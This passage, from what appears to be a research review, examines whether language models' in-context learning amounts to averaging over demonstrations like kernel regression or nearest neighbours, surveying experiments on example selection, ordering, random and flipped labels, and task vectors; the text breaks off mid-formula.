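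They then asked whether the language models were simply better nearest-neighbour predictors. They built 70 such predictors by combining seven numbers of neighbours, from one to 11, with five distance measures and two ways of weighting the neighbours. For all but one kind of function in this test, the nine most accurate predictors were all language models. The exception was Friedman #1, a standard benchmark that combines a sine, a square and two linear terms in five inputs. On that function, only Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet beat all 70.

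The language models did worse on data from randomly initialised neural networks. In the main rankings for those datasets, three ordinary nearest-neighbour predictors had average ranks between 10 and 16, ahead of Claude 3 Opus at 17 and GPT-4 at 22.5.

Some of the language models' lead comes from a poor choice of distance. None of the 70 predictors rescaled its inputs. In Friedman #2, one input ranges over more than 1,600 units and another over a single unit, yet the output depends mainly on their product. A difference of one unit counted equally in both, so the second input had almost no effect on the distance. On the linear functions, the predictors gave the irrelevant inputs as much weight as the relevant one. The comparison is therefore evidence against averaging over neighbours in the raw inputs, but not against a kernel that has learned which inputs matter, as the kernels in some small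 transformers have.

Asking a model how it reached its answer doesn't establish which method it used. When Vacareanu and colleagues let Claude 3 Opus explain a prediction on a linear task, it described averaging the two nearest neighbours, which it identified as examples 50 and 54, but the prompt contained only 50 examples. On Friedman #2, it wrote out a linear formula and gave its result as 436.60, close to the true output of 434.54, but the formula gives more than 3,600.

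### What the model already knows

A nearest-neighbour predictor can use only the prompt, whereas a language model can also use what it learned in training. For example, a language model may predict used-car prices more accurately because it has already learned that high mileage lowers a car's price.

*Learning vs Retrieval* (Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi, 2024) measured how the names of inputs affect language models' predictions, using real data on car prices, insurance costs and admission to graduate programmes. The study tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 3 70B with 10, 30 or 100 demonstrations. One version of the prompt gave the inputs their real names, and another called them "Feature 1", "Feature 2" and so on. The models were consistently more accurate with the real names. Misleading names, such as "married" in place of "smoker", gave about the same results as anonymous ones.

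The demonstrations also mattered, since the models did better with demonstrations and anonymous inputs than with real names and no demonstrations. Accuracy was lowest when Nafar and colleagues replaced the outputs in the prompt with random numbers, and it fell further as they added more of these demonstrations. The models were therefore using the outputs in the prompt, even when their stored knowledge would have given better predictions.

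A fair comparison with nearest neighbours needs anonymous inputs, which Vacareanu and colleagues used. Nafar and colleagues doubt that this excluded stored knowledge, because a model may have seen well-known benchmark functions in training. Vacareanu and colleagues tested that possibility by naming the Friedman benchmark in the prompt, which made no statistically significant difference. The models also performed well on functions the team had invented. Stored knowledge is therefore unlikely to account for most of the lead over nearest neighbours.

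### Functions with a known best predictor

Akata and colleagues tested Qwen-3 models on functions drawn from Gaussian processes. Half the functions came from a Gaussian kernel, which produces smooth curves, and half from a Matérn kernel with smoothness 1/2, which produces jagged ones. On such functions, no method can have a lower average error than Gaussian-process regression with the right kernel and noise level. The models' errors were below the nearest-neighbour level and generally close to those of Gaussian-process regression. The models with 14 and 32 billion parameters performed about equally well, and both did better than the one with eight billion.

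However, the nearest-neighbour level is a weak standard here, because with the paper's settings, copying the nearest demonstration cannot beat always answering zero. The paper gives the functions and the noise the same variance, 0.001. Even if a predictor copies a demonstration at exactly the query's position, its error has a variance of 0.002, because both the copied output and the true one contain noise. Always answering zero also gives 0.002, half from the function and half from the noise. The paper also calculates the nearest-neighbour level from a formula instead of running the predictor on the data, and the printed formula lacks a square root.

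An error close to the Gaussian process's is better evidence of learning, but the gap between always answering zero and knowing the function exactly is narrow. The average absolute error is about 0.036 for the first and 0.025 for the second. On some rapidly varying functions, the Qwen models had lower errors than the Gaussian process after a few demonstrations. No predictor can have a lower average error than an ideal reference, so the fitted Gaussian process was probably imperfect or the difference was due to chance.

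Other models did much worse. Of the Llama models, only the 70-billion-parameter model beat the nearest-neighbour level, and only occasionally. Both Mistral models performed very poorly. The Gemma 3 models did better than either family.

Akata and colleagues take the low errors as a sign that the Qwen models do not simply derive their predictions from earlier demonstrations. But Gaussian-process regression, a kernel method, also beats nearest neighbours in this test, and it derives its predictions from the demonstrations.

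### Which kernel fits a model's answers?

Akata and colleagues also tried to infer what kind of function the language models are biased towards. Given the same demonstrations as a model, a Gaussian process predicts a bell curve of possible outputs at the query. They calculated how likely the model's answer was under that curve, repeated this for several kernels, and took the kernel with the highest average likelihood as an estimate of the model's bias. For functions of one input, the Qwen models' answers were most likely under the Matérn kernel, which favours jagged functions, and least likely under the Gaussian kernel, which favours smooth ones, even when the demonstrations came from smooth functions.

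But the method favours rough kernels. A rough kernel allows a function to change a lot between demonstrations, so its bell curves are wider and give a higher likelihood to answers far from the predicted value. Suppose two kernels predict the same value, one with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other with 0.3. If the model's answer is 0.3 away from that value, it is about 18 times as likely under the wider curve, although both predictions are off by the same amount.

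Akata and colleagues demonstrated the problem by applying the method to Gaussian processes with known kernels. The method rated the predictions of a smooth-kernel process as much more likely under the jagged kernel. When they added the same extra variance to all the curves, some of the language models' answers became more likely under smooth kernels, so the apparent preference for roughness is unreliable. A preference for kernels with a short bandwidth remained after the correction.

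Even a method without this bias would only rank the candidate kernels, and one of them would rank first whether or not the model is smoothing over its demonstrations.

### Comparing individual answers

In *The Alchemy of Thought*, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) compared language models with nearest-neighbour voting, label by label, on six text-classification datasets. For each query, they used a separate sentence encoder to find the most similar training examples and gave these to both methods. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini with ten demonstrations.

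| Dataset | Nearest-neighbour accuracy | GPT-4o-mini accuracy | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 88% | 89% | 0.87 |
| News categories | 82% | 87% | 0.67 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 72% | 92% | 0.44 |
| Offensive prompts | 78% | 78% | 0.33 |
| Offensive language (SemEval-2019) | 46% | 70% | 0.30 |
| Human or machine authorship (AuTexTification) | 59% | 58% | 0.09 |

The two methods can be equally accurate without following the same procedure. On AuTexTification, they were almost equally accurate but agreed barely more often than chance. On offensive prompts, their accuracy was the same and their agreement was still low.

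High agreement is also hard to interpret, because two accurate classifiers must agree on most items. On AG News, which has four topics, the two methods would have agreed on about 79% of items (a kappa of roughly 0.72) even if they had made their mistakes independently. The observed kappa of 0.87 corresponds to about 90% agreement, so the methods did tend to make the same mistakes, though some of those may be on ambiguous stories that any classifier would get wrong.

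Narnoli and Surdeanu found that language models agreed slightly more with nearest-neighbour voting than with logistic regression, a linear classifier trained by gradient descent on the same examples. Agreement was also higher on datasets where the demonstrations were more relevant to the query. They suggest that models rely on relevant demonstrations and use stored knowledge when the demonstrations are less useful. The results on film reviews fit this idea, since GPT-4o-mini was already 92% accurate with a single demonstration. But the correlation between relevance and agreement, about 0.68 for GPT-4o-mini with ten demonstrations, is based on only six datasets and could easily be due to chance.

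A more basic limitation of the design is that the prompt contained only the examples that took part in the vote, so the nearest-neighbour answer was the most common label in the prompt. A model that always chose the most common label, without comparing any texts, would have agreed with it perfectly. To detect a similarity-weighted average, researchers need prompts in which the demonstrations most like the query have a minority label. A model that weights by similarity should often choose that label, while one that counts labels should not.

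## Why do similar examples make better prompts, and what does this show?

Language models usually answer more accurately when the demonstrations in the prompt resemble the query. Kernel regression has the same property, so this result is consistent with models averaging over their demonstrations. But similar demonstrations may instead help by making the task clearer, supplying facts or vocabulary that the model lacks, or containing an answer that it can copy.

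### Choosing the demonstrations

Researchers usually start with a pool of solved examples that is too large for the prompt. A separate sentence encoder turns the query and each input in the pool into vectors. A search program finds the inputs whose vectors are closest to the query's, puts them in order, and inserts them with their outputs before the query. The language model receives only these chosen examples from the pool, which is separate from its training data.

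In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* (2021), Liu, Shen and colleagues tested this method on factual questions. On a sample of 100, GPT-3 answered 46% correctly with the ten closest training questions in the prompt and 31% with the ten most distant. On the full test set, with 64 examples in the prompt, accuracy was 41.6% with similar examples and 28.6% with random ones. The results also depended on the encoder. On another set of questions, a general-purpose encoder did slightly worse than random choice (57.5% against 59.2%), while an encoder trained to compare sentences did better (62.4%).

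In *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning*, Rubin, Herzig and Berant (2021) used a language model's probabilities to train the search for demonstrations. For each training pair (x, y), they took 50 candidate demonstrations and scored each candidate e by P(y | e, x), the probability that the model assigned to the correct output y after seeing e and x. They then trained encoders to place x close to the five best candidates and far from the five worst. The tasks were to translate English into formal instructions, and the table shows the results for GPT-Neo (2.7 billion parameters).

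| Task | Random examples | Examples sharing words with the query | Learned search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting questions into steps (BREAK) | 1.7% | 26.0% | 31.9% |
| Commands to an assistant (MTOP) | 7.3% | 52.9% | 64.2% |
| Calendar and similar requests (SMCalFlow) | 8.9% | 46.1% | 54.3% |

The learned search is better at finding useful demonstrations, but it doesn't show how the model uses them. A candidate scores well if it raises the probability of the correct output, whatever the reason.

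### What kernel regression predicts

In kernel regression, choosing similar demonstrations works like narrowing the bandwidth. Suppose the true function changes by at most L per unit of distance, and every demonstration lies within distance r of the query. Apart from noise, each demonstration's output is then within Lr of the right answer, and so is any average of these outputs with non-negative weights. Closer demonstrations reduce r, which lowers this limit on the bias even if the model's bandwidth stays the same.

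The benefit of choosing similar examples should shrink as the prompt gets longer, because a long random prompt already contains some examples near the query. If a pool of N examples fills a D-dimensional space evenly and the prompt contains k of them chosen at random, the nearest example in the prompt is typically about (N/k)^(1/D) times as far from the query as the nearest in the pool. Banking-77, a dataset of customers' questions to a bank, has 10,003 training examples. If D were 5, this ratio would be 6.3 for a prompt with one example and 1.5 for a prompt with 1,500.

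Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, found that choosing similar examples helped less as the number of demonstrations grew. On Banking-77, it raised accuracy by 51.5 percentage points with one demonstration but by only 4.9 with 1,500.

The number of labels could also explain this result. Banking-77 has 77 labels, so a single random demonstration rarely has the right one, while 1,500 almost certainly include them all. The benefit of choosing similar examples would shrink as demonstrations were added, even if the model used the prompt only to learn which labels exist. Bertsch and colleagues saw signs of such learning in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. On a dataset with about 150 labels, the models' accuracy soon levelled off, but they continued to produce fewer invalid labels as demonstrations were added.

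Kernel regression also predicts that adding distant examples to a prompt full of near ones will change almost nothing. In Bertsch and colleagues' experiments, the search program added random examples once no more examples shared words with the query, and accuracy still rose slightly. This is weak evidence against the prediction because each test used 250 queries, so a change of a point or two could be due to chance. Accuracy with the longest prompts was also often slightly below its peak.

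Removing examples similar to the query should do more damage than removing dissimilar ones. In *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024) removed either the 10% of demonstrations most similar to the query or the 10% least similar. On classification tasks, removing the most similar ones did more harm. This was still true when they replaced those demonstrations with dissimilar ones that had the same labels, although the loss was smaller. So part of the original loss came from losing labels and part from losing similarity itself.

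On maths problems, summarisation and most reasoning tasks, it hardly mattered which examples Zou and colleagues removed. The examples were still useful, since Llama 3.1 70B did better on maths and summarisation with new examples than with repeated copies of old ones. An average of the examples, weighted by how similar their wording is to the query, doesn't explain these results. A kernel that matched maths problems by their method of solution might, but Zou and colleagues measured similarity by shared words and with a general sentence encoder.

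Bertsch and colleagues argue that long prompts help mainly because the model can retrieve relevant demonstrations from them. To test this, they let each demonstration attend only to its own block of examples, the two blocks before it and the first block in the prompt, while the query could still attend to all the demonstrations. With blocks of 50 examples, the model kept 95% of its normal performance on Banking-77.

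This is consistent with averaging, but also with a step of gradient descent, which adds up a separate contribution from each demonstration. With blocks of fewer than ten, accuracy fell almost to zero. The model therefore needed some context to interpret each demonstration, whereas the kernel regression formula treats the demonstrations as independent pairs.

### When varied examples beat similar ones

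Even in kernel regression, the nearest examples do not always give the best prediction. Suppose each output is ten times its input, the pool contains inputs of 2.5, 2.6 and 3.6, and the query is 3. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, the two nearest examples, 2.5 and 2.6, give a prediction of 25.5. The pair 2.6 and 3.6 gives 30.8, much closer to the correct answer of 30, because the two examples lie on opposite sides of the query and their errors partly cancel. So if more varied demonstrations work better, that is not by itself evidence against kernel regression.

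*Diverse Demonstrations Improve In-context Compositional Generalization* (Levy, Bogin and Berant, 2022) studies a harder case, where no example in the pool combines parts in the way the correct output does. For instance, the query might be a request to book a meeting with Jake's supervisor, when the pool only shows how to book a meeting with Jake and how to ask who Jake's supervisor is. The method uses a small model to predict which parts the output will need, then chooses demonstrations that together contain as many of those parts as possible.

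The experiments used Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained on code, with up to 24 demonstrations. On one set of calendar requests, accuracy was 50.3% with the nearest examples and 73.5% with examples chosen to cover the parts. On a harder set, choosing for coverage raised accuracy from 34.0% to 53.3%, although the average similarity between demonstrations and query fell slightly, from 0.50 to 0.47. The share of the needed parts that appeared in the prompt rose from 70% to 87%. On an artificial dataset, even random demonstrations (69.4%) did better than the nearest ones (61.8%).

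These results rule out averaging over complete outputs, because an average of stored programs can't produce a new one. The model could still be averaging over next tokens. Its context may most resemble one demonstration while it writes the first part of a program, and another later. The kernel would then have to depend on the model's position in the program as well as the wording of the request.

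Rubin and colleagues measured how often GPT-Neo's outputs reused the structure of a demonstration in the prompt, ignoring differences in names and other details. On MTOP, 84.5% of outputs did, and 71.6% of these were correct, compared with only 23.4% of outputs with a new structure. The model could therefore combine parts of different demonstrations, but not reliably.

In newer models, covering what the query needs also improves on similarity alone, though by less. Kweon, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning*, give a demonstration d the score

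r(x, d) = Σₜ (required topic)ₜ × (covered topic)ₜ / (model's knowledge)ₜ,

summed over topics t. A demonstration scores well if it covers topics that the query x needs and the model knows poorly. On six datasets, choosing similar demonstrations for Llama 3.1 8B raised accuracy by 0.9 to 19.8 points over random ones, and the topic method added another 1.3 to 3.4.

The kernel regression formula doesn't include the model's prior knowledge, so a benefit from the last term would be evidence that the formula is incomplete. However, the method also discourages repeated topics and still gives some weight to ordinary similarity, and the overall gains don't show how much each part contributed.

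### Similarity and usefulness

*Similar Is Not Useful* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the sharpest contrast between similarity and usefulness. It studied a model that controls a simulated robot arm and receives recorded demonstrations as context. Each task had 20 demonstrations. To measure each one's usefulness, the researchers ran the robot with 60 random sets of five and estimated how much each demonstration raised the success rate. They then tested different ways of choosing five demonstrations, using new starting positions.

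| How the five demonstrations were chosen | Success over 19 tasks |
|---|---|
| Highest measured usefulness | 66.4% |
| Most similar to the opening scene | 55.7% |
| At random | 55.5% |
| Lowest measured usefulness | 43.8% |

The robot needed demonstrations of the right task. On the tasks used to train it to follow demonstrations, its success rate fell from 87.9% to 1.7% when the demonstrations came from a different task. Visual similarity could identify the right task when the scenes looked different, but did no better than chance when two tasks shared a scene. Within a task, it was almost useless for predicting which demonstrations would help.

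A kernel regressor could show the same gap between similarity and usefulness, because a clumsy demonstration that closely resembles the current situation gets a large weight and does more harm. The system also still used similarity during the experiment, retrieving the four most similar video frames from the five chosen demonstrations at every step. The advantage of choosing by usefulness disappeared with sets of ten demonstrations, and the results come from one robot model, so they don't show that similarity is useless for language models.

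### Facts, vocabulary and answers to copy

Liu and colleagues' examples show several ways a similar demonstration can help. One question was which garden served as the model for the Mughal Gardens of Rashtrapati Bhavan, the Indian president's residence. The nearest demonstration was almost the same question, followed by its answer, the Persian style, so GPT-3 could answer correctly by copying its nearest neighbour.

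Another question asked where the Dewey decimal system came from. With random demonstrations, GPT-3 answered with a library. The similar demonstrations asked where other things came from, such as the formula for the area of a circle, and some of their answers were people's names. With these, GPT-3 correctly answered "Melvil Dewey", which was not among the answers shown. Averaging those answers could not have produced it. The demonstrations seem to have clarified what kind of answer the question required, and GPT-3 supplied the name from its training.

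The prompt may need to supply the vocabulary when a model writes in a formal language. Chang and Jia (2022), in *Data Curation Alone Can Stabilize In-context Learning*, note that a model translating requests into programs needs to see relevant programs to produce the right terms. For classification, they looked for fixed sets of examples that work for every query. This difference between the tasks may explain why random demonstrations did so badly on Rubin and colleagues' tasks.

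*Z-ICL* (Lyu, Min and colleagues, 2022) tested directly whether models copy labels by including a demonstration identical to the query. When that demonstration had the wrong label, GPT-J chose that label 73.9% of the time and the larger GPT-NeoX 81.7%. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) had found that random labels barely reduced accuracy. *Z-ICL* found this roughly true for randomly chosen demonstrations, but random labels did much more harm when the demonstrations were close to the query, as kernel regression predicts.

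### Comparing the model with a vote

Liu and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with a simple vote over the outputs of the retrieved demonstrations. *In-Context Learning for Text Classification with Many Labels* (Milios, Reddy and Bahdanau, 2023) compared LLaMA 2 70B, given 20 retrieved demonstrations, with a method that copies the label of the nearest example.

| Task and encoder | Vote or nearest example | Language model |
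|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, general encoder | 50.2% | 92.0% |
| Film reviews, encoder trained on sentiment | 92.5% | 93.4% |
| Factual questions, general encoder | 24.0% | 40.0% |
| Bank customers' questions (BANKING77) | 85.4% | 90.6% |
| Requests to an assistant (HWU64) | 75.5% | 89.8% |
| Requests in many domains (CLINC150) | 84.8% | 97.1% |

With the general encoder, the labels of the retrieved film reviews predicted the query's label no better than chance, yet GPT-3 was right 92% of the time. The prompt contained only three demonstrations. If each label had an independent 50% chance of matching the query's, all three would be wrong for one query in eight. An average of the labels with non-negative weights would get those queries wrong whatever its kernel, so it could be right at most 87.5% of the time. GPT-3 probably judged many of the reviews using knowledge from its training.

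With the encoder trained on sentiment, the vote was almost as accurate as GPT-3. But GPT-3 was already about 88% accurate with random demonstrations, so the similar accuracy doesn't show that it was voting. The gaps on the last three tasks are also hard to interpret, because LLaMA's prompts contained 20 examples while the simple method used one.

Milios and colleagues used another control to separate the effect of similarity from the effect of the labels in the prompt. They replaced each retrieved example with another from the same class, which kept the labels but made the inputs less similar to the query. On HWU64, accuracy fell for both OPT 175B and LLaMA 7B, so these models were not just choosing the most common label in the prompt. On an emotion dataset, the replacement made almost no difference.

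Even when similarity itself helps, the model may not be averaging the demonstrations' outputs. Suppose each output is the square of its input and the query is 2.5, so the correct answer is 6.25. A straight line through demonstrations at 0 and 5 predicts 12.5, while a line through demonstrations at 2 and 3 predicts 6.5. A model that fits a simple rule to its prompt therefore also benefits from similar examples, and this benefit is compatible with kernel regression but doesn't establish it.

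## Which effects of order, labels and instructions does averaging over examples fail to explain?

Reordering the demonstrations in a prompt can change a language model's answers, although it would not change an average of their labels. The model can also do better than chance when the labels are random, which averaging would not allow, and it can follow an instruction when there are no demonstrations to average. Han and colleagues concede that their theory explains neither the effect of order nor the small effect of random labels.

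### Reordering the same examples

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, put four labelled film reviews in all 24 possible orders and tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of several sizes. Some orders gave more than 85% accuracy on new reviews, while others left the same model close to guessing. A good order for one model could be bad for another. One order gave the largest GPT-2 model 88.7% accuracy and the next largest 51.6%.

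Most of the bad example orders made the model choose one label far too often. Correcting for that bias raised accuracy, but large differences between orders remained. The largest GPT-3 model's accuracy had a standard deviation across prompts of 0.6 points on film reviews, but 7.3 points when it had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones.

Accuracy varies less in newer models. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, built ten sets of demonstrations for each task, put each set in ten random orders, and measured accuracy on 500 test questions. They tested 14 open models with up to 27 billion parameters and GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model. On average, the standard deviation in accuracy was 2.0 points when the order changed and 2.3 when the demonstrations changed. In GPT-5 nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of demonstrations, though some of the variation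 could come from randomness in how it generates answers.

A kernel average would not vary with order at all, so it cannot explain even a two-point difference between orderings. In these models, the variation the formula leaves out is nearly as large as the variation it is supposed to explain.

Order matters more when the demonstrations contain worked reasoning. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) compared five random orders of the same demonstrations. With many demonstrations, accuracy varied little between orders on tasks without reasoning, but on reasoning tasks it varied more as the prompt got longer.

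### Random labels

Random labels contain no information about the right answer, so an average over them does no better than guessing, whatever the kernel. Min and colleagues replaced the labels of 16 demonstrations with random ones and tested six language models, each used in two ways, on 26 datasets. Scores fell by only 0 to 5 points. Replacing the demonstrations' inputs with unrelated text lowered scores more, by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. The demonstrations seem to have helped largely by showing what kind of text and which labels to expect.

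However, several of these models were hardly better than guessing on many datasets even with correct labels. A model that scores 53% on a two-way choice can lose only three points before it reaches chance. GPT-J lost nearly ten points on classification tasks when every label was wrong. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) tested LLaMA and Falcon models with flipped labels, so that "positive" meant negative and vice versa. Where the models had done better than guessing, flipping usually made them significantly worse. So models use the labels in the prompt, though less than they would if they averaged over the examples.

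### Flipped labels

Flipping the labels is a more exact test of kernel averaging. With two labels, flipping all of them turns a kernel average of p into 1 − p, so every answer switches. A kernel average that is right 90% of the time with correct labels must be right 10% of the time with flipped ones.

In Wei and colleagues (2023), *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, large models came closer than small ones to what averaging predicts for flipped labels. With 16 demonstrations per class, flipping the labels reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 90.3% to 22.5%, most of the way to the 9.7% that averaging predicts. Small models hardly changed their answers. They also lost much more accuracy than large ones when the labels were replaced with the arbitrary words "foo" and "bar". Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions,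 improved the accuracy of Google's PaLM models with "foo" and "bar" but made them follow flipped labels less.

In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) repeated the test on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on the two-label tasks. The last column is 100% minus the accuracy with correct labels.

| Task | Instruction only | Eight correct labels | Eight flipped labels | Flipped labels, if the model averaged |
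|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% | 7.5% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 92.4% | 93.7% | 48.4% | 6.3% |
| Hate speech (ETHOS) | 66.4% | 66.8% | 53.7% | 33.2% |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 69.2% | 64.6% | 44.7% | 35.4% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% | 21.6% |

On duplicate questions, wrong labels raised accuracy by 31 points over the instruction alone. No average of those labels would do that.

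Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size cannot flip their labels, partly because their "semantic override rate" was zero. But the rate counts answers that match both the correct label and its opposite, so it would be zero for any model. The accuracy figures show a partial effect that grew with the number of demonstrations. On film reviews, one flipped demonstration lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40. The prompts also began with an instruction to classify each review as positive or negative, which contradicted the flipped demonstrations.

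Other small models have learned flipped labels. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), every model tested, including two with little more than a billion parameters, learned them on tasks that require understanding a text in the prompt. One of the two, Mamba2, has no attention layers, so it could not have used attention to average the labels.

### Instructions without examples

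With no demonstrations, the kernel regression formula is undefined because it becomes zero divided by zero. Yet Llama 3.1 8B classified about nine in ten film reviews correctly from an instruction alone. On familiar tasks, stronger models gain little from demonstrations. When *TextReasoningBench* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 four examples and asked it to reason before answering, its score rose from 95.3 to 96.2 on film reviews and from 86.7 to 88.1 on news topics. The much smaller Qwen3-8B often improved by more than 10%.

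*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) also found that, with strong models, eight retrieved examples with worked solutions usually did no better than an instruction alone and mainly affected the format of the answer. On tasks like these, the examples have little effect for averaging to explain. Averaging matters more when the prompt defines something new, such as an arbitrary label.

### Moving a task without its examples

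Some experiments remove the demonstrations before the model sees the real query. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave models prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →" and saved the internal vector at the last arrow from an intermediate layer. When they then ran the model on "Corn →" alone, with the saved vector replacing the one at the arrow, it answered "Yellow".

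Hendel and colleagues call the saved vector a task vector. On 18 simple tasks, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital, this procedure kept 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary prompts. Without the vector or any demonstrations, the models reached only 10–20%. The vector also had more influence than demonstrations of another task. After examples of turning verbs into the past tense, a model with the vector for "-ing" forms produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

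Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced a similar vector to particular attention heads. They gave the model prompts with shuffled labels and replaced one head's output at a time with its average output on correctly labelled prompts. They kept the heads that did most to restore the right answer (ten of 448 in GPT-J). The sum of these heads' average outputs is the function vector for the task. On queries that the models could answer with ten demonstrations, adding the vector to a prompt without demonstrations raised accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. The method also worked in ordinary sentences. With the vector for antonyms, GPT-J completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the opposite of x 68% of the time, compared with 0.3% without it.

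A model that averages labels has to compare the query with each demonstration. That is impossible in these experiments because the demonstrations are gone when the real query arrives, and any earlier comparison used a different query. The answer, "Yellow", was also not among the demonstration labels. The language model seems to have recognised a task it already knew (task recognition) and applied it to the new word.

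This is strong evidence against label averaging on such tasks, but label averaging was already implausible there because the prompt usually doesn't contain the right answer. With arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", the prompt is the only source of the answer, and Gao and Gao found heads that match the query's class and copy labels in that setting.

### Averaging tasks instead of labels

A task vector may itself be an average over the demonstrations. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) extracted a separate function vector for each demonstration by blocking the last token's attention to the other demonstrations. A weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the vector from the full prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (1 means the same direction). Adding the sum to prompts without demonstrations recovered most of the full vector's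 effect. The main results come from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model.

This partly reconciles task vectors with averaging, but not with kernel regression over labels. The model averages descriptions of the task, with weights that depend mostly on something other than similarity to the query. On ordinary prompts, later demonstrations usually got more weight. To see whether content also mattered, Wang and colleagues mixed clear demonstrations with ambiguous ones. For instance, "cut → cut" could show either the past tense or copying, while "go → went" fits only the past tense. In one such task with ten demonstrations, the three clear ones received 61% of the heads' attention to the demonstrations. That share fell to 32% when the researchers prevented the demonstrations from attending to one another.

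They also corrupted the information from the query and from the demonstrations separately. On most ambiguous tasks, corrupting the query mainly reduced the total attention to the demonstrations, while corrupting the demonstrations changed which ones the heads preferred. In capitalisation tasks, however, the query had more influence on which demonstrations the heads preferred. An example's clarity depends on its output as well as its input, so these weights are not those of a linear smoother. Wang and colleagues suggest that such an average could also explain why random labels do little harm, because the errors of individual demonstrations would partly cancel out, but they didn't test this.

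### Which defences of averaging make new predictions?

Averaging over examples can account for order effects if the kernel compares positions as well as texts. Giving recent demonstrations more weight would then explain why some orders favour one label. But the position weights can be chosen to fit almost any result. If the demonstrations are equally similar to the query and each counts half as much as the one after it, predictions differ more between random orders as the prompt gets longer, up to a limit. If the weights decline linearly instead, predictions differ less as the prompt gets longer. One choice suits reasoning tasks and the other suits classification. The model therefore predicts order effects only if researchers measure the position weights on some prompts and use them to predict answers on others.

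Adding a prior from pretraining is more informative. Let p₀(y | x) be the model's probability for label y without demonstrations, and let m be the weight of this prior. The prediction becomes

p(y | x) = [m p₀(y | x) + Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) 1(yᵢ = y)] / [m + Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)],

where 1(yᵢ = y) is 1 if demonstration i has label y and 0 otherwise. With no demonstrations, the formula gives p₀, so an instruction can suffice. Suppose p₀ is 0.9 for the correct label, m is 4, and the similarities add up to 4. If random labels split that weight evenly, the correct label still gets 0.7. If all of it goes to a flipped label, the correct one gets 0.45 and loses.

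This version predicts that overturning a strong prior takes more flipped demonstrations than overturning a weak one, and researchers could estimate m from correct labels before testing it on flipped ones. But it doesn't predict that larger models follow flipped labels more readily, since their priors are presumably at least as strong. A defender would have to choose a smaller m for larger models after seeing the results. The duplicate questions are harder to explain, because the prior was already wrong more often than right. Adding flipped labels should therefore have lowered accuracy, but it rose to 71.6%.

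Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a related formula. It adds evidence from the demonstrations to the logarithm of the prior odds of a task, with each further demonstration counting for less. They gave Llama 3.1 8B demonstrations that answered yes-or-no questions as a particular persona would, such as a narcissist. Averaged over five personas, the correlation between the formula's predictions and the model's behaviour on held-out data was 0.98. This result supports including a prior, but it does not support the kernel, because the formula counts demonstrations without comparing them to the query.

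A system can also be designed to combine a prior with an average. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) describes Batch-ICL, which runs the model on each demonstration separately, measures how each changes the label probabilities, and applies the combined change to the prediction made without demonstrations. The order of the demonstrations can't affect the result. This shows that such a combination can classify text, but it doesn't show that a model reading an ordinary prompt computes it.

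Finally, averaging could be one component among several, but that claim is compatible with any result until someone specifies what the component averages and what it cannot do. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* gives a specific example from small transformers. One head spreads its attention widely over the prompt instead of selecting close matches, and averages the information into a task vector that encodes how probable each training task is.

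*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a task vector works like a single demonstration whose input x̄ and output ȳ are weighted sums of the original inputs and outputs. In its simplified model, one demonstration supports only the rule W = ȳx̄ᵀ, which turns every input into a multiple of ȳ. A task that runs in both directions, such as switching the case of a letter, requires both y = Wx and x = Wy. Both x and y must then be multiples of ȳ, and the two equations hold only if y equals x or −x. The paper therefore predicts that task vectors will fail on most two-way tasks.

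In Llama 7B, task vectors gave 91% accuracy for changing letters to upper case and 99% for changing them to lower case, but 55% when the prompt mixed the two. They still worked for copying letters (98%) and fairly well for antonyms (73%), which roughly correspond to the two exceptions. With the full prompt, the model changed the case of every letter correctly in both directions, so it must have used information from the demonstrations that the single averaged vector did not contain.

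## When does a model average over the tasks it was trained on?

A model could average over remembered tasks instead of the demonstrations in the prompt. It would store the rules it learned in training, weight each one by how well it fits the prompt, and average their predictions for the query. Researchers have studied this mainly in linear regression, where they can calculate exactly what a model that had perfectly memorised its training tasks would predict.

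### The memorising and generalising predictors

Suppose every training prompt comes from one of T linear tasks with coefficients w₁ to w_T, and the labels contain noise with variance σ². The best predictor for such prompts gives task t the weight

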